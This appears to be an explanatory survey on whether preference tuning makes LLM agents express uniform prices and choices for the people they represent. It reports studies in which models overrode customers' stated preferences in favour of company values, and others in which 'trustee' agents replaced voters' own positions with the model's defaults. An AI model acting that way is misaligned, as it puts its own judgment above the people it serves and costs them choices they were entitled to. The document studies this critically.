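# Does preference tuning homogenize the valuations AI agents express for the people they represent?

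## Principals, agents and preference tuning

A language model agent is software that uses a large language model to take actions for someone as well as answer questions. People now use such agents to shop, compare offers and bargain. The models learned part of their behavior from human judgments that developers pooled into one training signal. Researchers have begun to ask whether that training makes agents express much the same valuations, whoever they represent.

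A person might ask an agent to get a seat for Saturday's concert "at a sensible price". The agent finds a seat at the back of the upper tier for $60, one at the side for $110 and one near the stage for $190. The instruction rules out none of them. To choose, the agent has to settle how many dollars a better view is worth to this person, who has not said. The figure it acts on therefore comes from a record of earlier requests, a guess about who is asking, or a tendency that training left in the model.

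A spending cap limits an agent's discretion but doesn't remove it. Lador (2025), of Google Cloud, describes a buyer who wants two tickets and will spend no more than $200. The cap rules out a pair at $260, but it doesn't determine whether the buyer would prefer a pair near the stage for $190 or a pair at the back for $90. Payment standards for agents leave similar discretion. Under the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who will not be present approves a set of constraints, and the agent then assembles and approves a purchase that fits them. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The merchant's software checks the purchase against the constraints, and any purchase that meets them passes, even if the user would not have chosen it.

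This sort of delegation has quickly become part of ordinary life. In September 2026 Meta (2026) introduced Muse, a personal agent that fills in forms, negotiates for people and remembers what matters to them. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), Mastercard's head of product attributes a sudden rise in shopping by agents to mass-market agents such as Muse. PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search* (2026) reports that 45% of consumers are comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase, while 95% have at least one concern. Muse asks for approval before it buys, which gives some protection, but a person who approves one seat may never see the seats the agent passed over. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI in company decisions, argues that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off.

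The principal is the person or organization an agent acts for, such as the ticket buyer. The agent is the language model system that chooses, ranks, bids or bargains for the principal. A valuation is how much an option is worth to someone. It can be a price, such as the $130 above which the buyer would rather stay home, which economists call the buyer's willingness to pay. It can also be a ranking of the three seats, a choice of one, or a weight in a trade-off, such as $4 for every row closer to the stage. Buying the $110 seat shows only that the agent put it ahead of the other two at those prices, whereas a stated price or weight can also be used to predict what the agent would do if the prices changed. A model's default valuation is the one it expresses when the instructions do not settle the matter.

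### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build the model inside an agent in stages. They start with a base model, a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

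In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to answer instructions by imitating examples of good responses. Preference tuning instead uses judgments of which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats preference tuning as a family of methods, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best known.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of RLHF, describing how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote sample responses for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked batches of four to nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise judgments. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives a response to a prompt a single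 score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two responses' scores matches the odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. The language model then writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them without further input from the labelers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Engineers call the language model at this stage the policy.

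The worry about pooling begins with that single number. The InstructGPT reward model takes in the prompt and the response but has no input for who is judging. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to limit costs, only one person judged most of the comparisons. When people's preferences differ, the score can reflect the split but not who prefers which response. Ouyang and colleagues described their target as the preferences of a specific group and warned that, where labelers disagree, aligning to the average preference may be undesirable.

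Their data also suggest that much of the disagreement did not reflect stable personal taste. They divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's judgments with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in their training data. The difference is small, but all the labelers had passed the same screening test, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

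The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, so a policy trained hard enough on the reward alone will find strange responses that score well. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to measure that distance, and its weight is written β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, though some papers use the inverse, so that a larger number means a weaker penalty. The penalty also bears directly on homogenization, because it helps to preserve variety and so keeps the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer to each prompt.

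*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which points out that second use, shows how to skip the reward model. The balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution, in which the reward of a response, relative to others for the same prompt, depends on how much more probable the tuned model makes that response than the starting model did. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores. DPO trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the model has the order most wrong. It needs less computation than RLHF and is simpler to run, but it pursues the same goal, with the same β and the same pooled judgments.

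Preference tuning is only part of post-training today. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of reward: automatic checks of mathematics and code, and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to a response. Even a developer that runs RLHF may rely on human judgments that others collected. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses a ready-made open reward model instead of new human labels. Any other developer can use the same reward model, so two models from different developers may have been trained against the same one.

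### An old problem of delegation

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the modern economic study of delegation between people to a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling. They define agency as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do some work for it and hands over part of the power to decide. When the two parties' interests or information differ, the principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on giving assurances, and some value is still lost because the agent's decisions depart from what the principal would have chosen. Jensen and Meckling called this last cost the residual loss. In the ticket example, it is how much less the purchase is worth to the buyer than the buyer's own pick would have been.

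In the textbook case, a human agent shirks or pursues private gain. With a language model agent, the problem is mostly what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the specification gap: nobody can write down an objective completely, and the agent optimizes what the principal did write. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still act in ways their users would not want.

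*Behavioural feasible set* recounts Wouter Dessein's 2002 result in economic theory that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. A firm can look for an employee who meets that condition, but a single language model serves millions of principals, and no fixed set of preferences is close to all of theirs.

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, argued early that conflict is unavoidable because developers align a model with a small sample of labelers and then release it to users with very different values. They tested for this conflict with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 960 runs of a small shopping task. The prompt told the model to act for a customer and also gave it a company's values. In one version, the company was OpenAI and the customer preferred Nazi propaganda films to romantic comedies. The models overrode the customer in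 every condition. In the other, the company was Shell and the customer wanted an electric car. The models overrode this customer only some of the time, depending partly on who would read their explanation. The experiment shows that an agent may act against a stated preference. It reveals little about tuning, because the company's values were given in the prompt as a stand-in for trained ones, and few people would object to overriding the customer's choice of films.

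*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gave the question its present economic form and proposed a new field of study. Consumer theory assumes that people differ in income, taste and experience, and that their differing willingness to pay adds up to a demand curve. If everyone shops through an agent, the curve adds up the agents' valuations instead. Reusens and colleagues suspect that these vary less than people's do. One open question they list is whether shared model weights could homogenize preferences without collusion. Buyers normally have to coordinate to act as a bloc, but agents that run on the same model might do so without communicating.

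Suppose a hundred people want a ticket. Half would pay up to $60 and half up to $180, but every agent uses the average, $120. If tickets cost $150, the agents buy none, although fifty people would have bought one. If tickets cost $100, the agents buy a hundred, although only fifty people would have bought one, and the other fifty pay $40 more than the ticket is worth to them. A test that compared only average valuations would miss these errors, because the agents' average is correct.

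Reusens and colleagues set out a research agenda and offer no new data. They also say that different models can arrive at different price limits and that a profile of the user can make agents' behavior more varied, both of which work against homogenization.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that preference tuning homogenizes the valuations of agents joins four statements, and each needs its own evidence.

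1. Outputs narrow: after post-training, a model gives a smaller range of answers to open questions than its base model did.
2. The narrowing reaches valuations: prices, rankings, choices and trade-off weights bunch together, and not only wording and tone.
3. It survives principal-specific instructions: agents go on valuing things alike after each has received a description of what its own principal wants.
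4. Preference tuning is the cause, rather than the pretraining text, supervised fine-tuning or some other part of the system.

Narrower outputs do not necessarily mean narrower valuations, though the two are easy to confuse because "preference" has two meanings here. Labelers state preferences between responses, while principals have preferences between things like concert seats. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts by use, text generation was the most common category at 45.6%, followed by question answering and brainstorming, and no category covered buying or bargaining. A model could learn from labelers' judgments to write every answer in the same agreeable style and still put different prices on a seat.

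The same experiment also provides some evidence against the third statement. Labelers found that InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints in a prompt more often than the original GPT-3 did. Preference tuning may therefore make a model's behavior less varied when the principal gives no instructions, but more responsive to the instructions the principal does give. Much then depends on how completely people describe what they want, and a request for a sensible price specifies very little.

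To explain the uniformity, Reusens and colleagues point first to models' tendency to reproduce average patterns in their training data, and then to the overlapping data, similar architectures and related alignment procedures of the industry's leading models. They do not single out preference tuning. All of these influences shape a finished commercial agent, so researchers cannot separate their effects by observing uniform behavior in such agents. To isolate preference tuning, they have to compare versions of one model from just before and just after that stage.

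## What counts as homogenized valuations

To test whether preference tuning makes agents' valuations more alike, researchers first have to define "alike." Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, surveys research on how much language models' outputs vary and finds the terms fragmented, largely because researchers rarely state what a given task requires. In open-ended conversation, for example, different people should get different responses, while one person's responses should stay consistent with that person's preferences. An agent's valuations should likewise vary across the people it represents and stay consistent for each of them, so researchers cannot tell good behavior from bad with a single diversity score.

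Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want tickets to the same concert. Ana would pay at most $40, Ben $80 and Chloe $120. Each has an agent, and a researcher asks each agent many times what a ticket is worth to the buyer it represents. The table gives five patterns the researcher might find. The variances are in squared dollars and are calculated with the three buyers as the whole population.

| Pattern | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Chloe's agent | Variance between principals | Variance between runs |
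|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $80 | $80 | $80 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect transmission | $40 | $80 | $120 | 1,067 | 0 |
| Random pick | $40, $80 or $120 | $40, $80 or $120 | $40, $80 or $120 | 0 | 1,067 |
| Compression | $60 | $80 | $100 | 267 | 0 |
| Shift | $60 | $100 | $140 | 1,067 | 0 |

Erasure and compression both bring the agents' valuations closer together, but compression preserves their order. Compression still costs the buyers money. At a price of $50, Ana's agent buys a ticket that is worth only $40 to her, and at $110 Chloe's agent passes up one that is worth $120 to her. The shift adds $20 to every valuation, which makes the agents overpay, but it preserves the $40 gaps between buyers. A developer who noticed the shift could subtract the $20, and could reverse exact compression by doubling each valuation's distance from $80. Nothing can reverse erasure, because the valuations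 no longer contain any information about how much each buyer wants the ticket. The transmission slope is the average change in the agent's valuation when the principal's rises by one dollar. It is 0 under erasure, 0.5 under compression and 1 under the shift.

Real models mix these patterns. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, 31 facts, such as age, country and personal values, about each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent, and the researchers compared these answers with the respondent's own. The models' average answers differed from the human averages by about half a standard deviation, which is a shift. The models also compressed the differences between profiles on some questions and exaggerated them on others. When a change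 of profile raised the typical human answer by one point, Gemini's answer rose by 2.0 points on whether most people can be trusted, but by 0.28 points on interest in politics. The study measured attitudes, not prices, but its results suggest that a model could compress one kind of valuation while exaggerating another.

### Differences between people and differences between runs

Let P stand for the principal and V for the valuation that the agent gives on one run. The law of total variance splits the overall variance of V into two terms:

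Var(V) = Var(E[V | P]) + E[Var(V | P)]

E[V | P] is the agent's average valuation for one principal over many runs. The first term on the right is the variance of those averages across principals. The second is the variance across runs for a single principal, averaged over all principals.

Perfect transmission and the random pick have the same total variance, 1,067, but it lies entirely between people under perfect transmission and entirely within each person's agent under the random pick. If we pooled the agents' answers without names, we would find $40, $80 and $120 in equal proportions under both patterns. Average demand would also be the same at every price. At $100, for example, the agents would buy one ticket on average. Under perfect transmission that ticket goes to Chloe, who gains $20. Each buyer has a one-in-three chance of getting a ticket under the random pick, and the three together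 lose $20 on average.

Conversely, total variance can fall while every difference between principals survives. Suppose a model's agents for three buyers state average valuations of $40, $80 and $120, but on any run each agent is equally likely to be $20 too low, correct or $20 too high. The total variance is 1,333. Training that removes this scatter lowers the variance to 1,067 but leaves the averages unchanged, and all three buyers are better off.

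Two studies have measured the split, with very different results. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 profiles. On average, 82.5% of the variance came from stable differences between profiles and 17.5% from differences between runs. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 invented personas and compared seven features of the language. In MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation, and the rest came from differences among the introductions written for the same persona. Yet this model's self-introductions were the most complex of all, by the researchers' estimate of how many independent ways the texts varied. Chance variation does little harm in a self-introduction, but in an agent's price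 limit it would have the same effect as the random pick.

The split also affects how researchers should collect data. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, a 2026 paper on comparing models, applies the same law to prompts and responses to derive sampling error. With N prompts and M responses to each, the error variance of an average is the between-prompt variance divided by N, plus the within-prompt variance divided by N × M. If principals take the place of prompts, extra runs for each principal shrink only the second part, so asking Ana's agent a thousand times cannot make up for having too few principals.

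Spread between principals is still not enough, because the valuations also have to match the people they represent. If Ana's agent said $120 and Chloe's said $40, the variance between principals would remain 1,067. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) make this point in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by shuffling a model's predictions among people, which leaves the average and the spread on each question unchanged but destroys the match with individuals. The predictions explained 4.4% of the variance in how people departed from the average answer before the shuffle, and at most 0.04% afterwards. Similarly, the GPT-5-mini answers collected by Suchecki and Florès differed stably from profile to profile, but their correlation with the answers of the people described was only 0.26.

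A person's choices vary partly by chance, but also because people like more than one kind of thing. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, separate how distinctive a person's choices are from how diverse they are. They had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that a user already followed, 50 times for each of 1,000 users. An agent with a profile of the user preserved more of the user's distinctiveness than a generic agent did, but it narrowed the range of topics more. Personalization can thus keep Ana's choices different from Ben's while representing a narrower range of her tastes. An agent should choose consistently for a principal when the same question recurs, but its choices should not all be of one kind.

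### Four kinds of homogenization

The word homogenization covers at least four findings about models, and none of them entails the next.

Default narrowing is concentration on few answers when no one has asked for a particular view. For example, an agent told nothing about its principal might answer $80 on nearly every run. The best-known evidence is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same query was above 0.8, where the maximum is 1. The queries named no principal, so the result concerns variation between runs. It also concerns similarity of text, which can differ from similarity of substance. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) recommends judging whether two responses differ in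 a way that matters to the user for that task. By that standard, two differently worded recommendations of the same $110 seat count as the same response.

A model with a narrow default may still follow instructions perfectly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but switches when it learns that the user is vegan. They define steerability loss as a decline in how well such instructions work, with other perspectives emerging only under stronger or less natural prompting, or not at all. They stress that a model can have a narrow default without steerability loss, or the reverse, although their training experiments produced both. In the ticket example, an agent that says $80 by default is steerable if it says $40 once Ana has told it her limit.

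Compression across principals is a property of a whole group of agents and the information they hold. A model can lose some steerability without causing compression. For example, it might no longer act on a description such as "someone who puts experiences before savings" but still follow a stated figure. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all state figures, their agents' valuations will differ exactly as their own do. Compression can also occur in a fully steerable model if none of the three has told their agent anything useful.

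Agreement between different companies' models is another separate matter. One company's agents might report $60, $80 and $100 while another's report $100, $120 and $140. Both sets compress the differences by half, but they disagree about every buyer. Two companies' agents might also agree because both report the uncompressed values of $40, $80 and $120. As Reusens and colleagues noted, models differ, so agents that run on different models may give different prices for Ana and Ben for reasons unrelated to either of them.

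The evidence on this kind of agreement is mixed, and models that write similar sentences can evidently still weigh people's interests differently. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between responses from different models, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. But *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of recommendations for groups, found that models disagreed clearly when choosing for people whose preferences conflicted. In one experiment, where nobody had said who should decide how to combine the preferences, GPT made the choice favored by one of two reference rules 95.5% of the time, Qwen 59.2% and Claude 43.9%. Large differences remained when users explicitly left the decision to the model.

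These findings also need a standard of comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier study compared responses to one query with responses to unrelated queries, which share neither topic nor format. They looked at pairs of responses that answered the same query with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the 0.8 similarity mark. Part of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of the effect survives, since the original same-query pairs passed the mark two to three times as often. For agents, the natural standard is the principals' own valuations. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all valued the ticket at $80, three agents that said $80 would be representing them correctly.

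### When a good guess looks like compression

Agents can produce the compressed pattern without any defect in their training. Suppose an agent knows that buyers in general value the ticket at $80 on average, but has only a rough clue to its own principal's figure, such as one past purchase. The clue equals the true figure plus an error that averages zero. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between buyers:

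reliability = variance of true valuations ÷ (variance of true valuations + variance of errors)

The agent wants the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Among estimates that are linear in the clue, the best one starts at the population average and moves toward the clue by a fraction equal to the reliability:

estimate = 80 + reliability × (clue − 80)

Ana's clues average $40, so with a reliability of 0.5, the estimates for her average 80 + 0.5 × (40 − 80), or $60. The estimates for Ben average $80 and those for Chloe $100. Statisticians call this shrinkage toward the mean. It helps because clues are often wrong. An agent that took every clue at face value would have a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about $33, which is no better than ignoring the clues and using $80 for everyone. Shrinkage cuts the typical error to about $23.

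Shrinkage resembles compression only on average. In the table, Ana's agent says exactly $60 every time, so arithmetic recovers her $40. With shrinkage, the agent might estimate $45 from one clue and $75 from another. Stretching the estimates away from $80 would restore the average gaps between buyers but also magnify the errors.

Shrinkage is the main alternative explanation to the claim that preference tuning homogenizes valuations, because it doesn't depend on tuning. A careful human assistant who knew as little as the agent would do the same. Shrinkage also complicates comparisons of a model before and after tuning. If tuning makes the model better at judging weak clues, the tuned agents may give more similar valuations than the untuned ones and still come closer to what each principal wants.

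### Adding information

Giving the agent better information should help distinguish the two explanations. If the valuations are bunched because the agent is guessing well from limited information, the spread should return as the information improves. For example, the best estimates average $44, $80 and $116 at a reliability of 0.9, and $40, $80 and $120 at a reliability of 1. If training has biased the agent toward one figure, the valuations should stay bunched even when it has the information it needs. Good guesses should also cluster around the buyers' real average, while a bias from training could center on any figure.

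Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a version of this test. Their digital twins are language models that answer as a particular person after reading information about them. They compared twins with real people on 164 outcomes in 19 studies, giving the model no personal information, demographic facts only, or the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The average correlation with the real answers rose from 0.08 to 0.15 and then to 0.20. When the model had the earlier answers, the twins' answers still varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

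Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins' answers are "overly 'shrunk' towards a base model". Their base model is GPT-4.1 without personal information, which is already fully post-trained, so the result can't show that tuning in particular is responsible. It is also unclear whether the answers shrank too far. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records and up to 650 participants' answers to each question, and the correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. Best guesses that correlate at 0.29 with people's answers have only 29% of their standard deviation. When Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed the twins' data, they found that the twins' answers had a median of 63% of the standard deviation of people's answers. The twins' answers therefore varied less than people's, but about twice as much as the information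 the twins were given seems to have justified.

The survey profiles support the same conclusion. Suchecki and Florès found that the 31 facts predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, so the best guesses from those facts would have had 19% of the human variance. The profiles produced variance in Gemini's answers equal to 62% of the human figure, and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. The models relied on the profile far more heavily than real people's answers warranted, particularly on stated values that resembled the question. Human spread is therefore the wrong benchmark when an agent knows little about the person. It is also slightly too wide when the agent knows everything, because people are inconsistent. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked people the same questions twice, and estimated that 61% of the variance in individual departures from the average answer was stable.

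The test can also be run in reverse, by removing information. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question, GPT-5-mini's answers kept about 70% of their variance, and the share choosing the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. A sensible guesser with less information would do roughly the same. On three questions, however, the profiles produced more variance than before, which simple shrinkage toward the average does not predict. Nor does it explain why the average answers shifted by half a standard deviation, since good guesses would have centered on the human average.

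A failure to regain individual differences is hard to interpret if the added information has little to do with the question. Ahn and colleagues found that a twin captured far more of people's stable, question-specific views on ten policy questions than on 29 others. They could not tell whether the records lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. Their fine-tuning results show that the test should also check whether any regained spread matches the actual differences between people. Training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the question-specific views it captured explained less of the variance in people's departures from the average answer, 1.7% instead of 4.3%.

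When an agent is making a purchase, a researcher can avoid most of this ambiguity by telling it the valuation. If Ana tells her agent that her limit is $40 and it still acts as if the limit were $60, a lack of information cannot explain the difference.

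## Which preferences an agent should carry

Comparing an agent's behavior with Ana's $40 limit is a fair test only if the ticket is worth $40 to her. She might say $40 but regularly pay $70. The transmission slope relates the agent's valuations to the principal's, so the result depends on which of the principal's valuations the researcher uses.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, for example in an instruction to an agent. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. A person's considered interests are what they would want for themselves after seeing the relevant facts and thinking them over.

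Gym memberships show how what people say they want, what they do, and what they would choose on reflection can all differ. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although they could have bought a 10-visit pass at $10 a visit. Suppose one such member asks an agent to arrange his exercise for next year and says he wants to go three times a week. At that rate the membership costs about $6 a visit, so his stated preference favors renewing it, but his past attendance favors the pass. If he compared his goal with his attendance, he might instead book classes that charge him for not turning up, because he wants to exercise more and now knows that a membership won't make him. The agent could defend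 any of these purchases as faithful to his preferences.

### Telling an agent and showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared stated and revealed preferences as ways of instructing an agent. Subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. While they could still see those choices, they each wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. Later they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents.

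For each subject, the researchers set up two agents on Claude Opus 4.5. One received only the subject's 13 earlier choices, and the other only the subject's written instructions. Subjects had a reason to write carefully because their bonuses could depend on either agent's decisions. The final sample was 267 US adults, after the researchers dropped 23 people who had pasted in text and six whose instructions were useless.

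The agent given a subject's earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for the agent given the subject's written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the score from instructions, provided they came from the less obvious lottery pairs. The instructions seem to have done worse mostly because of what people wrote in them. When Claude wrote instructions from a subject's 13 choices, an agent that followed them scored 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own.

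An agent that knew nothing about the person it represented matched 65% of that person's choices. Such an agent has no reason to choose differently for different people, so it can reach that score while erasing every difference between them. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents individuals.

Written instructions did worst for people whose choices depart from standard theory. Someone might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but also take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Among subjects who showed no such pattern, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional pattern, up to four, lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Ellis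 and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts to describe, and that their choices combine those parts without the people having to spell them out.

The two Claude agents predicted different choices in 25% of cases. In these conflicts, an agent given both the choices and the instructions sided with the instructions 67% of the time. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the figure was 49%. They attribute the gap to post-training, arguing that Anthropic's training on written principles prioritizes a user's stated goals in a way that OpenAI's RLHF does not. They did not test this explanation, and the two models differ in many other respects.

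The comparison somewhat favors choices, because the researchers graded both agents against further choices. If a subject wrote "always take the higher average payout" and then broke that rule, the agent that followed it scored lower, even if the subject would have preferred the rule on reflection. Letting people pick the method doesn't solve the problem either. Among subjects for whom one agent did better, only 56% chose that agent to decide for them, a rate the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

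### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice for elected representatives. A delegate does what the voters would do, while a trustee decides independently what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of extrapolated volition takes the trustee's role much further. Under this proposal, an AI system would pursue what people would want if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to think.

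Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on US policy questions. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented voters, and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on each voter's behalf. Five proposals covered topics on which experts largely agree (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoridated water and childhood vaccination). Another ten were contested, including those on the minimum wage, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

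As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's own vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be if the proposal passed and if it failed. In one version it gave separate scores for the short and long term, which the researchers combined with a weight α between 0 and 1:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The trustee voted for the outcome with the higher U. In another version, the model scored six five-year periods, and the researchers discounted the later scores. They also asked each model for its own position without describing a voter, to get its default.

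Weighting the long term heavily moved votes toward the experts' positions. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of voters under the delegate to nearly 100% under the trustee. On contested proposals, the same weighting moved votes toward the model's default. GPT-4o's votes matched its default for 63% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee, while Claude Sonnet's rose from 57% to 72%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, so the variance between voters, which is p(1 − p) where p is the share voting yes, fell from 0.24 to 0.07.

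The change was much larger for Republican voters than for Democrats. On contested proposals, Republicans' agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62%, while Democrats' fell from 92% to 86%. One invented Republican is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. The delegate predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. The trustee scored her welfare with the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it, and voted yes. Its reasoning covered her money and security but left out her view of what government should do.

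It is unclear whether expert opinion itself influenced the trustee's votes, because the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on almost every consensus item. A trustee that merely drifted toward its default would have produced much the same improvement. The wording of proposals also affected the votes. As a trustee, GPT-4o cast its default vote for nearly every voter on five of the ten contested proposals. When the researchers reversed the wording of those five, agreement with the default was between 65% and 95%. Because the voters were invented, nobody could ask them whether they accepted the trustee's judgment.

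### Errors and unusual tastes

Convergence between agents can still be good. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want the same kind of seat but buy from different websites, and Ana's site adds a $25 fee that she doesn't notice. Agents that all used the cheapest site would behave more alike than the buyers do, and Ana would be better off.

People often revise their choices when shown that they are inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked subjects whether they wanted certain rules of consistent choice to make decisions for them. One rule was that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should get A rather than C. About 85% of subjects wanted a given rule to choose for them. They then often broke the same rules when choosing between lotteries, and the researchers showed them the conflict. In 47% of these cases, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule. In 13%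 they gave up the rule, and in just over a third they left the conflict unresolved. An agent that copied subjects' original choices would have poorly represented those who changed them. Agents that followed a rule would also choose more alike than their principals did wherever the rule allows only one answer.

An agent cannot always tell an error from an unusual taste. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) revised Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Nielsen and Rehbeck had mixed sensible rules with deliberately absurd ones, which may have made the sensible ones look more attractive. Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules, made it easier to compare what the lotteries would pay in the same event, and let participants revise any decision. About 70% of the rule violations that they could clearly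 interpret were intentional.

One of their problems shows why a person might break a rule on purpose. Its two lotteries both offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. Otherwise they pay nothing. An agent that looked only at these odds would call choosing the second lottery a mistake. But there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing and the second pays €30, and someone who would bitterly regret missing that €30 could reasonably choose the second. For this rule, intentional violations did not clearly outnumber mistakes, so an agent that always corrected the choice would help some people and override the deliberate choices of others.

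More observation of a person's behavior would not settle such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior, biases included. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). Any R is compatible with any behavior, because the planner might produce that behavior whatever the person wants.

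An observer cannot work out what a person wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. If we reverse everything the person is supposed to want, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of its goals, the two changes cancel out. The behavior is the same, and the new explanation is barely longer than the old one. An explanation in which the person never makes mistakes and wants to do exactly what they do is simpler than a realistic account of their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from observation alone.

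The gym member's record, for instance, fits both a man who wants to exercise but lacks willpower and one who likes being a member and has no wish to go. Asking him helps, but the agent must still assume how accurately people report what they want. When one model serves millions of principals, it may apply the same assumptions about error to all of them, making their agents more alike even where the principals differ. The lottery experiments suggest that this convergence is a correction if the person, once shown the conflict, would accept the change.

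### When the preferences do not settle the choice

Sometimes a principal has no preference for the agent to carry. A person who has never heard of a band may have no price in mind for a ticket. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. It notes that most tests of shopping agents supply a complete preference at the start. Rational shrinkage does not cover this case, because it estimates a figure that already exists. In other cases the person has preferences but has not told the agent enough for it to choose between the options.

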